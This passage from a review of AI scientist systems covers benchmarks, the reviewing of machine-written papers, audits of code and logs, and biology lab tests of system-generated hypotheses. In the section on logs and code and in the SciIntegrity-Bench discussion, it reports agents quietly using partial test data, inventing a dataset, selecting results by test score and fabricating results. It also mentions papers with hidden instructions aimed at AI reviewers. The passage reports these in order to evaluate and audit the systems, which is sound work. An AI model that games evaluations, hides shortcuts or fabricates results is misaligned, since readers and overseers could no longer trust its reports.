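Nam and colleagues tried the system on 107 problems from papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. It improved on the published method in 86 of them, or 80.4%. Among those 86, the median improvement was 7.7%. A few very large gains pulled the average up to 25.2%.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the system tries many ideas on a benchmark, keeps the best and reports its gain on the same benchmark. The 20 forecasting models had the same problem. Testing the winners on new data would show how much of the gain remains. Nam and colleagues describe such a test for one of the methods, a forecasting tool that also worked on datasets from other domains without retraining.

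On 33 problems from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the average run took two to three days and cost $3,765. That is at least 250 times the cost of a paper in the test by Beel and colleagues, and most of the money went to repeated experiments. The extra rounds had diminishing returns. On 49 problems from another conference, the largest gains and most of the winning ideas came early.

Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of the papers with accepted papers written by people. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal quality and higher numbers favour ScientistTwo, their average overall score was 3.0. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly preferred the human papers for the soundness of the method (2.9). The system attempted 38 problems from that conference and succeeded on 33, so the comparison leaves out its five failures.

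The team also audited the papers for some of the faults that Beel and colleagues and Trehan and Chopra had found. When the system ran without its correcting agents, one of its 50 solutions broke the rules of the task, 19 of its 1,840 references were invented, and 11 of its 50 papers described a method that did not match the code. With the agents switched on, the system discarded the solution that broke the rules, and the audit found none of these faults in the other 49 papers.

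This is a large improvement on the invented results of 2024. However, when the paper and code don't match, the system rewrites the paper. Readers then get an accurate description of the experiment, but if the original idea was lost during coding, this step doesn't restore it.

ScientistTwo's developers chose the problems, ran the tests and organised the human review. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no public release of the system, which would make an independent test like the one done on The AI Scientist difficult. The problems came with datasets, metrics and a published method to beat, so ScientistTwo did not face some of the decisions that Trehan and Chopra's agents got wrong, such as picking a test hard enough to show a difference.

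In one case, the system built on its own work. It improved a published method for splitting text into tokens, the units that language models read, by 10.9%. The team then made the new method the baseline, and the system improved on it by another 9.6%, and then by 8.2%. Each result shaped the next method, but the problem and the measure of success stayed the same. Nam and colleagues say future work should go beyond local refinements of algorithms towards new theoretical formulations.

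### How quickly these limits go out of date

A failure recorded with one model may not occur with the next. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. In 2024, the top score on its hardest tasks was 21%. A model from late 2025 reached 78%, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, and the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved.

MLE-bench, which enters agents in past machine-learning competitions, shows a similar rise. The best agent earned medals in 17% of the competitions in October 2024 and 64% in February 2026. *Pro2 Agent* (2026) reports 70.7% with 24 hours per competition and 76.0% with 48 hours. Both figures come from the agent's developers. The agent keeps a written record of what is limiting performance, possible solutions, the evidence for each and how confident it is, whereas other agents mainly track code and scores. The developers credit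 this record with better first solutions and fewer wasted attempts.

Terminal-Bench Science, released in August 2026, is closer to ordinary research. Its 70 tasks come from real scientific workflows, such as analysing data, running simulations and fitting models. These were the scores in September 2026:

| Model | Tasks completed | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | The benchmark team |
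| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | The benchmark team |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | Anthropic, the model's developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | OpenAI, the model's developer |

The two highest scores come from companies reporting on their own products, so most of the apparent progress is self-reported. Developers may also use a different harness or more computing time than the benchmark team, and either can raise a score. But the gap between 22% and 53% is large enough that some of the improvement is probably real.

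ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8, at the bottom of the table, to write its code. In the study of open research problems from the first section, an agent built on the same model worked for six days, and experts rejected both of its papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that a reported limit applies to a model together with the system around it. They also note that the two studies are not a controlled comparison, since ScientistTwo's tasks had executable metrics. This could explain much of the difference in results, because a system with a reliable score can recover from bad ideas by trying again.

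Repeating the older failure studies with current models would help separate weaknesses of the models from weaknesses of the set-up. Beel and colleagues published their code, and Trehan and Chopra released their prompts and outputs. The planning idea would probably be the most informative to repeat, with the same instructions and time limits. This would show whether a newer agent repairs the slow training code or again replaces the method it was supposed to test.

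## How machine-written papers are reviewed, and what reviewers found

Most AI scientist systems write a paper after finishing their experiments. Developers have had these papers reviewed by language models, by conference reviewers who didn't know which papers were machine-written, and by people who checked the code as well as the text. The verdicts depend heavily on who reviews a paper and what they get to see.

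### The Automated Reviewer

Sakana AI wanted scores for more papers than people could read, so it built the Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini model and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Yamada and colleagues, the program extracts a paper's text and asks the model for a review with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. It does this five times with the same prompt, getting different reviews because the model's output varies from run to run. The same model then reads all five reviews and acts as area chair, the person at a conference who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

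Five reviews from one model can all contain the same mistake, as Co-Scientist's debates can. The reviewer also doesn't see the code or experiment logs, and it doesn't search the literature, so it judges novelty from what the model learned in training.

The team tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, where the real decisions are public. One set of 1,000 papers dates from 2017 to 2024, so the model may have seen the decisions in training. Another set dates from 2025, after its training data ended. To compare the reviewer with humans, the team used an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. The team treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other's against them.

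| Measure | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing gives 0.5. The human committee accepted 48% of the accepted papers and rejected 83% of the rejected ones. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the accepted papers and rejected 48% of the rejected ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about the same as the committee's, but it was more likely to accept rejected papers, while the committee was more likely to reject accepted ones.

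Sakana AI concludes that its reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers". That holds only if accepting a bad paper and rejecting a good one are equally harmful. Suppose 30 of 100 submitted papers are good, meaning that the conference would accept them. At the error rates for 2017–2024, the Automated Reviewer accepts about 25 of the good papers and 31 or 32 of the others, so about 44% of the papers it accepts are good. The human committee accepts about 14 good papers and 12 others, so about 55% are good. If only 5 of the 100 papers were good, these shares would fall to about 9% for the Automated Reviewer and 13% for the committee. A system that writes papers in bulk may be closer to this second case.

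The Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than human reviewers. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers that are accepted, but it also depends on how many papers in the pool are good. About 44% of the 2025 papers were accepted, so a program that accepted everything would score 0.61 on them, close to the Automated Reviewer's 0.67. The same program would score only 0.42 on the NeurIPS papers.

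One sentence in the prompt can change the balance of errors. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers it was unsure about, it accepted 18% of the papers that had been rejected and rejected 41% of those that had been accepted. In the example with 30 good papers, about 58% of the papers it accepted would then be good, slightly more than for the human committee. When they told it to accept papers if in doubt, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. They kept the original prompt because neither change meaningfully improved the results overall, but a team that wanted to filter out weak papers would have reason to choose the stricter version.

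The human figures also show how inconsistent conference review is. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, and one accepted only 99 of the 206 papers that the other accepted. Many of the "wrongly rejected" papers were probably borderline. Yamada and colleagues also point out that the human and model tests used papers from different conferences, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Do newer models write better papers?

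The Automated Reviewer also supplies the evidence that papers improve when The AI Scientist uses a newer language model, which Sakana AI calls "a clear scaling law". The reviewer's leniency doesn't undermine this trend if it gives every paper an extra point, because papers by old and new models gain equally.

A bigger problem is that the Automated Reviewer may reward better writing. It reads only the text, and newer models write more fluently whether or not their experiments improve. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a study in which changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content changed AI reviewers' scores. In another study it cites, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the set-up. These studies used other reviewing programs, but nothing in the Automated Reviewer's design would prevent the same errors.

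The reviewer is also only modestly good at ranking papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both written by people, it scores the accepted one higher about two times out of three. But Yamada and colleagues inspected the papers from the template version themselves and agreed with the reviewer that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best ones. The trend therefore probably reflects some real improvement, though how much is uncertain. Human experts could settle this by scoring a sample of papers from old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one.

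### Three papers at a workshop

Sakana AI also submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, with permission from the conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper because it didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for disclosing AI authorship.

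The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana researchers also reviewed the three papers and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The Automated Reviewer, with its usual prompt, also placed all three below the conference bar. When the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, the Automated Reviewer placed only the successful paper above the bar. That is encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would give the same result a third of the time.

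People selected the papers at every stage, and the counts show how much material they started with:

| Final paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks to recombine familiar parts | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Calibration when training labels contain errors | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests in images | 136 | 16 | 6 |

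The three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 drafts. People checked topic, code and formatting, and removed ideas that seemed too hard for current models. For the pest paper, they also steered the prompt towards practical fields such as agriculture, picked several public datasets, and chose an idea that suited one of them. Nobody edited the final text, but "one paper in three" applies to the submissions, not to the system's usual output. Fujimura's study, by contrast, reported every evaluated run, but only models have reviewed those papers.

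Three submissions are also too few to show much about the quality of each paper. If each had a 30% chance of acceptance, the team would get at least one acceptance about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Even at 10% per paper, it would get at least one about 27% of the time. If each had the workshop's average chance of 70%, the team would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time. The result is consistent with papers well below the workshop's average, but it doesn't rule out average ones.

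The workshop's preference for negative results probably helped the successful paper too, because a main conference might have been less welcoming.

Papers from other systems have reached main conferences, but with more human help. ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, accepted a paper produced by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. Yamada and colleagues say that people steered its experiments and made its figures. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that extends a method for training neural networks, which the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk. People thoroughly checked and edited the paper before submission, and the team describes the system as a tool that researchers used. ScientistTwo's papers did well against accepted conference papers, as the previous section described, but its developers organised that review, which left out the failed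 attempts.

### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where every paper had to have an AI system as its main author and people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models reviewed each complete paper on a scale from 1 to 6, and 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert. The organisers accepted 48 papers based on both the AI and human reviews.

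The model reviewers differed a lot:

| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on past ICLR papers to bring the models' scores closer to human ones. Even so, a paper's chances would have depended heavily on which model reviewed it. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", but the human reviewer thought either the experiments were unfinished or the paper showed only the favourable results.

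The gap between Gemini's scores and the experts' may look larger than it really is. A paper needed a high average score to reach the experts, so papers that Gemini had overrated were more likely to be among the 79. Experts never read the other 174 papers, so the conference's results don't show how many good ones the models rejected.

The models did find real mistakes. One flagged a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three flagged a paper whose abstract contradicted its results. A separate program searched the web for every reference and couldn't find at least one in about 56% of the submissions. Another program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

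Submitters also reported how much of the work AI had done on the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing. AI did at least 95% of the work at all four stages in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more, but the difference amounts to about four of the 48 accepted papers and could be chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

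The division of labour is more informative about research agendas. People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Only 16.7% of the accepted papers used a specialised research agent, so the conference mostly shows what researchers can do with general-purpose models, not what AI scientist systems do on their own.

### What logs and code reveal

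Even a careful reader can't detect some faults from the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory on a task they invented so that it couldn't have been in the models' training data. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

In one experiment, researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed the best known score on each, and asked each system to choose four. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets, but only 18.0% when the researchers hid the scores. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever the order of the list. Its papers could make these choices look reasoned.

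In another experiment, the researchers tested for cheating by randomly flipping the labels on 20% or 30% of the test data, so an honest method could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist-v2 trained on the test data. But one Agent Laboratory run scored 71% when the expected maximum was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the test data. In another run, Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset to save time. Neither paper mentioned this. The AI Scientist-v2 did similar things in several runs, and its papers didn't always disclose them.

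The researchers also examined how each system chooses which result to write about. They took five finished attempts and swapped the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. Both systems tended to pick the attempt with the high test score. Researchers normally keep test data for a single final check, to avoid picking a lucky attempt. The paper would report only the chosen attempt, so a reader couldn't tell how many others there had been.

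Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such faults. When it saw only the paper, it was right about whether the paper had a fault 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* gives 53.7% and 81.5% for the same comparison, apparently from a later version of the study. Some of the faults in the test set were planted, so the figures don't show how often systems make these mistakes. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every machine-written paper.

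A paper by the template version of The AI Scientist described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", a mistake that a careful reader can catch. It also named the wrong graphics processors, which nobody could have known without a record of the run.

Checking the records can be partly automatic. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit with four checks:

- Rerunning the code gives the score in the paper, within a margin for random variation.
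- The code follows the rules of the task.
- Every reference exists.
- The method in the paper is the one in the code.

Nam and colleagues used the same audit on ScientistTwo. These checks catch serious faults, but a paper whose experiment used the easiest datasets could still pass all four, because its score would be real and its description accurate.

*FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated research system. Human reviewers compared the claims in its papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. The most common problem, found in 22.7% of the 282 reviews, was a flawed experimental design. Reviewers also found papers that didn't match their code, numbers with no traceable source and references that didn't exist. Judging whether an experiment fairly tests an idea still takes someone who understands the field.

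### More papers than reviewers

According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days, at an average cost of $1,040 each. If three reviewers spent four hours each on every paper, the reviews would take 1,200 hours, or 30 40-hour weeks for one person. Reading the logs as well would take longer.

Skipping the checks would be risky. *SciIntegrity-Bench* put systems in situations where the honest response was to admit they couldn't complete the task, and they fabricated or misrepresented something in 34.2% of 231 runs. The situations were designed to be tempting, so the rate should be lower in ordinary research, but nobody can tell in advance which papers are affected.

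Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that fully reviewing the output of their own agent swarms would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest unless that part is typical. They also observe that peer review assumes that authors have already checked their own work. When a system produces more than its users can read, reviewers get papers that no person has checked.

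Checking AI output is already a burden in ordinary research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. By their own estimates, most of them still saved time overall.

Mathematics has a partial solution, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof by computer. Laboratory sciences and most of machine learning have nothing comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and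 Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month. Their review includes confirming that the statement in Lean matches the mathematical claim, which the software can't do.

Conferences are also trying AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. At Agents4Science, models read every paper and people read only the best-scoring third. This saves people a lot of time, but it works only if the models rarely reject good papers. Organisers could check this with little extra work by sending human experts a random sample of the rejected papers, mixed in with those that passed.

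## How system-generated hypotheses are tested in biology laboratories

A biology experiment needs living cells and people or machines to handle them, whereas a machine-learning experiment can run on the same computer as the system that proposed it. According to *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), a biological idea becomes testable only once it is translated into samples, reagents, device actions, quality checks and measurements that work on real instruments. FutureHouse and Google had people do that work when they tested hypotheses from Robin and Co-Scientist, while a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used robots for most of it.

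### Robin's loop

Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a system that starts with the name of a disease and writes general questions about it. Crow, an agent that searches the literature, answers each question with a short report. Robin uses the reports to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each mechanism, Crow describes a way to model it in cultured cells and a laboratory test (assay) that would show whether a drug helps. A language model compares these descriptions in pairs, and the highest-ranked one determines the experiment.

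Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in that assay. Falcon, an agent that writes longer literature reviews, evaluates each drug, and a second round of paired comparisons ranks them. People run the assay and upload the data with a short request for the type of analysis they want. Finch, the data analysis agent, writes and runs the code. Finch's choices vary from run to run, so Robin can start ten separate analyses and look for a consensus. Robin uses the results to suggest follow-up experiments and the next set of drugs. The cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

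Robin uses a language model as a judge to rank its drug proposals according to human preferences. Experts compared pairs of proposals, and another language model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. This shows that the judge reproduces the experts' preferences, but it does not show whether the drugs they prefer work.

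Robin was originally an agent that could choose which tool to call next, but it almost always called its tools in the same order, so the team replaced the agent with a script that calls them in a fixed order.

### From macular degeneration to ripasudil

The team chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss with few treatments. The disease mainly damages the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells. RPE cells swallow and digest the worn-out ends of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, but do this less well in people with the disease.

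Robin reviewed 151 papers and ranked increasing phagocytosis first among ten mechanisms. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs, and the team tested the top five candidates, one of them a pair of drugs. Finch found that Y-27632, a research compound, increased phagocytosis, and a human analysis of the same data gave the same result. Y-27632 blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

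Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the first round covered ten drugs, not five. The preprint's own list of compounds fits ten better. It names 21 substances, two of them used together, which makes 20 treatments, or two rounds of ten. The number affects how impressive the first hit was, since finding a working drug among five is a better result than finding one among ten.

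Robin next proposed RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out what Y-27632 does to the cells. The team ran the experiment, and a person matched the raw sequences to the human genome. Finch then compared treated with untreated cells. The gene ABCA1 was three times as active in the treated cells. It encodes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell, and a related gene, ABCA4, is already linked to macular degeneration.

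Ghareeb and colleagues call the pump ABCA1 a possible new drug target, but the experiment shows only that its gene's activity rose along with phagocytosis. To test whether the pump contributes to the drug's effect, researchers would have to block it and see whether the drug still works. The team also says the changes in gene activity might follow any treatment that greatly increases phagocytosis.

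In the second round, Robin used the earlier laboratory results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. People decided how many drugs to test and when to stop.

### How large the effect was

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with cells that received only the solvent. A person who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. The preprint gives both figures but doesn't explain the gap. It describes the two analyses as similar, except that the person also subtracted a small background signal.

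Subtracting background would normally raise the ratio of treated to untreated readings. If treated cells read 150 and untreated cells 100, the ratio is 1.5, and subtracting a background of 20 from each raises it to about 1.6 (130 to 80). The subtraction therefore can't explain why the human figure was so much lower. Later reporting on the study gives Finch's figure as 1.89-fold, so the smaller effect is probably the real one.

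The comparison between the two drugs is also uncertain. The team took each dose from the literature, choosing the highest when it found several, and tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar. Ripasudil may have done better because its dose was higher. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure, but they still treat ripasudil's result as evidence that Robin improves its hypotheses over successive rounds.

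Robin suggested giving the RPE cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they swallow in the eye, but the team used particles from the bacterium *E. coli* because they were available. These particles glow once they reach the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Cells may take in bacterial particles by a different route, so a drug could increase the glow without improving the process that fails in the disease.

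Rodriques and colleagues say that people carried out the physical work while "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This is true of most of the hypotheses and the overall strategy, but people also picked the disease, the doses and the substitute particles, and turned Robin's outline into a protocol that a laboratory could follow. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on prompts from experts in the field to produce reliable results.

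### Whether the link was already in the literature

After the preprint appeared, other scientists pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes an outside neuroscientist, Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania. Kording said the value of the work depends on whether the idea was new, and that the team would probably admit that "anyone in the field would have known" the hypothesis was meaningful.

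The FutureHouse team replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Earlier proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and other retinal diseases. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist on the team, said the two forms have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they progress. His colleague Andrew White welcomed the comment that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because it means people believe the idea. The team also said the discovery was not a "move 37", a reference to a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo.

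The preprint's reference list largely supports the critics. It includes a 2021 paper by Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann whose title states that blocking Rho kinase restores phagocytosis in RPE cells lacking a particular receptor. When Ghareeb and colleagues traced where Robin got the idea of using Y-27632, they found a single paper in its literature search that described the compound improving phagocytosis in human RPE cells. That paper, *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, is a 2023 review of phagocytosis in the disease Robin was studying.

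The literature already linked the drug class to phagocytosis and phagocytosis to the disease. Robin combined these links to propose a treatment for the dry form. This may well have been the first such proposal, but it closely followed from a review on the subject. Finnemann later became a co-author of the *Nature* version, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

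The *Nature* version includes a second drug, KL001, that may be a better test of originality. Its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reprints, reports that KL001 also worked in cell culture. Rodriques and colleagues say in an update that KL001 acts by changing the cells' circadian rhythm, their internal daily clock. To their knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism for increasing RPE phagocytosis. KL001 was already on the preprint's list of compounds, but the main text didn't present it as a finding. The update also mentions tests in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from human tissue and should resemble the eye more closely than the long-established cell line in the preprint.

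### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Co-Scientist's work largely ends once its debates and ranking have produced a list of hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues say that experts guided the system and set priorities for the laboratory in all three validation studies.

The first study looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People chose the disease and limited the search to a curated list of 2,300 approved drugs. Cancer specialists then picked five of the 30 top-ranked proposals, choosing those they expected to act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells grown in the laboratory.

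Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was the most potent of the three. The usual measure of potency is the IC50, the concentration that halves a culture's growth or survival, so a lower number means a stronger drug. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines, and much higher in a comparison line without leukaemia. But in an earlier mid-stage clinical trial, binimetinib alone had little effect in leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested using it as a first treatment instead. The assay confirms that the drug acts on leukaemia cells, which the trial already gave reason to suspect, but it can't show whether treating patients earlier would help.

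The team then asked for candidates with no earlier use or laboratory evidence in this leukaemia. Experts reviewed the list and took the top three. Only KIRA6, the compound whose novelty Co-Scientist had rated as moderate, gave a promising result, and it varied widely between cell lines:

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6, in nanomolar |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (no leukaemia) | 180 |
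| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, which is a good sign for leukaemias that resemble KG-1a. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, however, a dose strong enough to halve the leukaemia cells would harm the comparison cells more. The two drugs that failed had little effect on MOLM-13, the line least sensitive to KIRA6. If the team tested those drugs only in MOLM-13, the drugs may have looked less effective than they would have in KG-1a.

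Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the team tested in two cell lines. In MOLM-13, most combinations were synergistic, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, some were synergistic, and in others the drugs worked against each other.

### Liver fibrosis and gene transfer

The second study concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Scientists asked Co-Scientist to suggest epigenetic targets (proteins that change gene activity without altering the DNA sequence) and drugs that act on them. Experts selected three top-ranked targets. Drugs against two of them reduced signs of fibrosis in organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, without poisoning the cells. One of the two drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat a cancer. This is somewhat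 stronger evidence than the leukaemia result because organoids contain several types of cell and are closer to a real liver than a single cell line is.

The third study differed because the researchers already knew the answer. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Their experiments had shown why these islands occur in so many bacterial species, but they hadn't yet published the explanation when they asked Co-Scientist the same question. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the islands interact with the tails of different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

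The match is impressive, but the question and the earlier literature contained much of the answer. A phage consists of a capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and determines which species the phage can enter. Penadés's group had reported in *Cell Host & Microbe* in 2023 that the islands make their own capsids, need only tails from phages, and occur in distantly related bacteria. Borrowing tails from many phages is therefore a natural explanation for the islands' wide spread.

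Co-Scientist searches published work, so it could have drawn on the 2023 paper. The remaining step was to suggest that the islands use tails from phages of different species. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first without seeing the new experiments, and working out what published findings imply is useful. But the result is weaker evidence of discovery than the phrase "unpublished finding" suggests. It also covers only one question, which the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how often the system would get such questions right.

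A commentary by Elemento in *Nature* made a similar point about Robin. According to the trade publication Clinical Laboratory International, he observed that the confirmed hypotheses in both papers mostly recombine facts from the literature. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in machine-learning ideas, where models connected existing lines of work far more often than people did. This tendency may be an advantage in drug research, because finding an unnoticed use for an approved drug in a second disease can be very valuable.

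### The Chalmers yeast system

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, went furthest in removing people from the laboratory. The senior author, Ross King, also led the work on Adam, and the new system studies baker's yeast using the hardware of his second robot, Eve.

The software starts with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which gene deletions make it sensitive to lithium. A logic program searches them for patterns that many deletion strains share. The software then uses regression to link each pattern to the amounts of amino acids that other researchers measured in those strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. One was that cells with little of the amino acid arginine tolerate lithium poorly, so adding arginine should help them.

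The system picks the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid and chooses another amino acid as a control. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o write several experimental plans, select one and convert it into instructions for machines. Robots mix the solutions, grow the yeast for 20 hours, take samples and prepare them for a mass spectrometer, which measures the substances inside the cells. Software then tests whether growth changed as predicted.

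People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates, copied files between machines that weren't on the same network, and checked each plan for safety. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, quotes King as saying that scientists remain essential for defining research priorities and judging the broader meaning of findings.

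Growth changed in the predicted direction for only two of the seven initial hypotheses. The clearer result was that arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and each millimolar of arginine reduced it by a further 19.0% beyond the separate effects of the two substances. The control amino acid had a smaller effect. Glutamate also made cells more sensitive to spermine, a compound that cells make themselves, as predicted. But the amount of glutamate inside the cells didn't rise, so the mechanism must have been different from the hypothesized one.

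Three predictions got the direction of the effect wrong, and two experiments showed little effect. One of the wrong predictions, that glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, led to a new hypothesis. Glutamate made the cells more resistant, and the software ranked the substances inside the cells that correlated with better growth under formic acid. The next experiment tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had in stock, and each millimolar improved growth under formic acid by about 7%.

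Brunnsåker and colleagues say that nobody had shown this effect before. They also warn that both substances are highly toxic on their own, which may distort the measurement. The effect passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the experiment needs repeating because the hypothesis came out of a failed one and has been confirmed only once. The paper traces the hypothesis to the glutamate experiment in the text but to an acetic acid experiment in a table note. The glutamate experiment is the more likely origin, since it is the one that used formic acid.

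The system had hypothesised that the amino acid proline lowers resistance to formic acid. Proline had already served as a control in the aminoadipate test, and a search of the database of past results found those data. They showed no such effect, so the hypothesis could be given lower priority without a new experiment.

### Which steps ran without people

| Step | Robin | Co-Scientist | Chalmers system |
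|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People name a disease | People write a research goal | People choose the organism, the facts and the form of the hypotheses |
| Picking hypotheses to test | People take drugs from the top of the ranking | Experts choose from the top of the list | Software chooses, and people check safety |
| Planning the experiment | Robin outlines it, and people adapt it | Scientists, partly using the system's reasoning | Language-model agents |
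| Handling the cells | People | People | Mostly robots |
| Analysing the data | Finch, with prompts from people | Scientists | Software |
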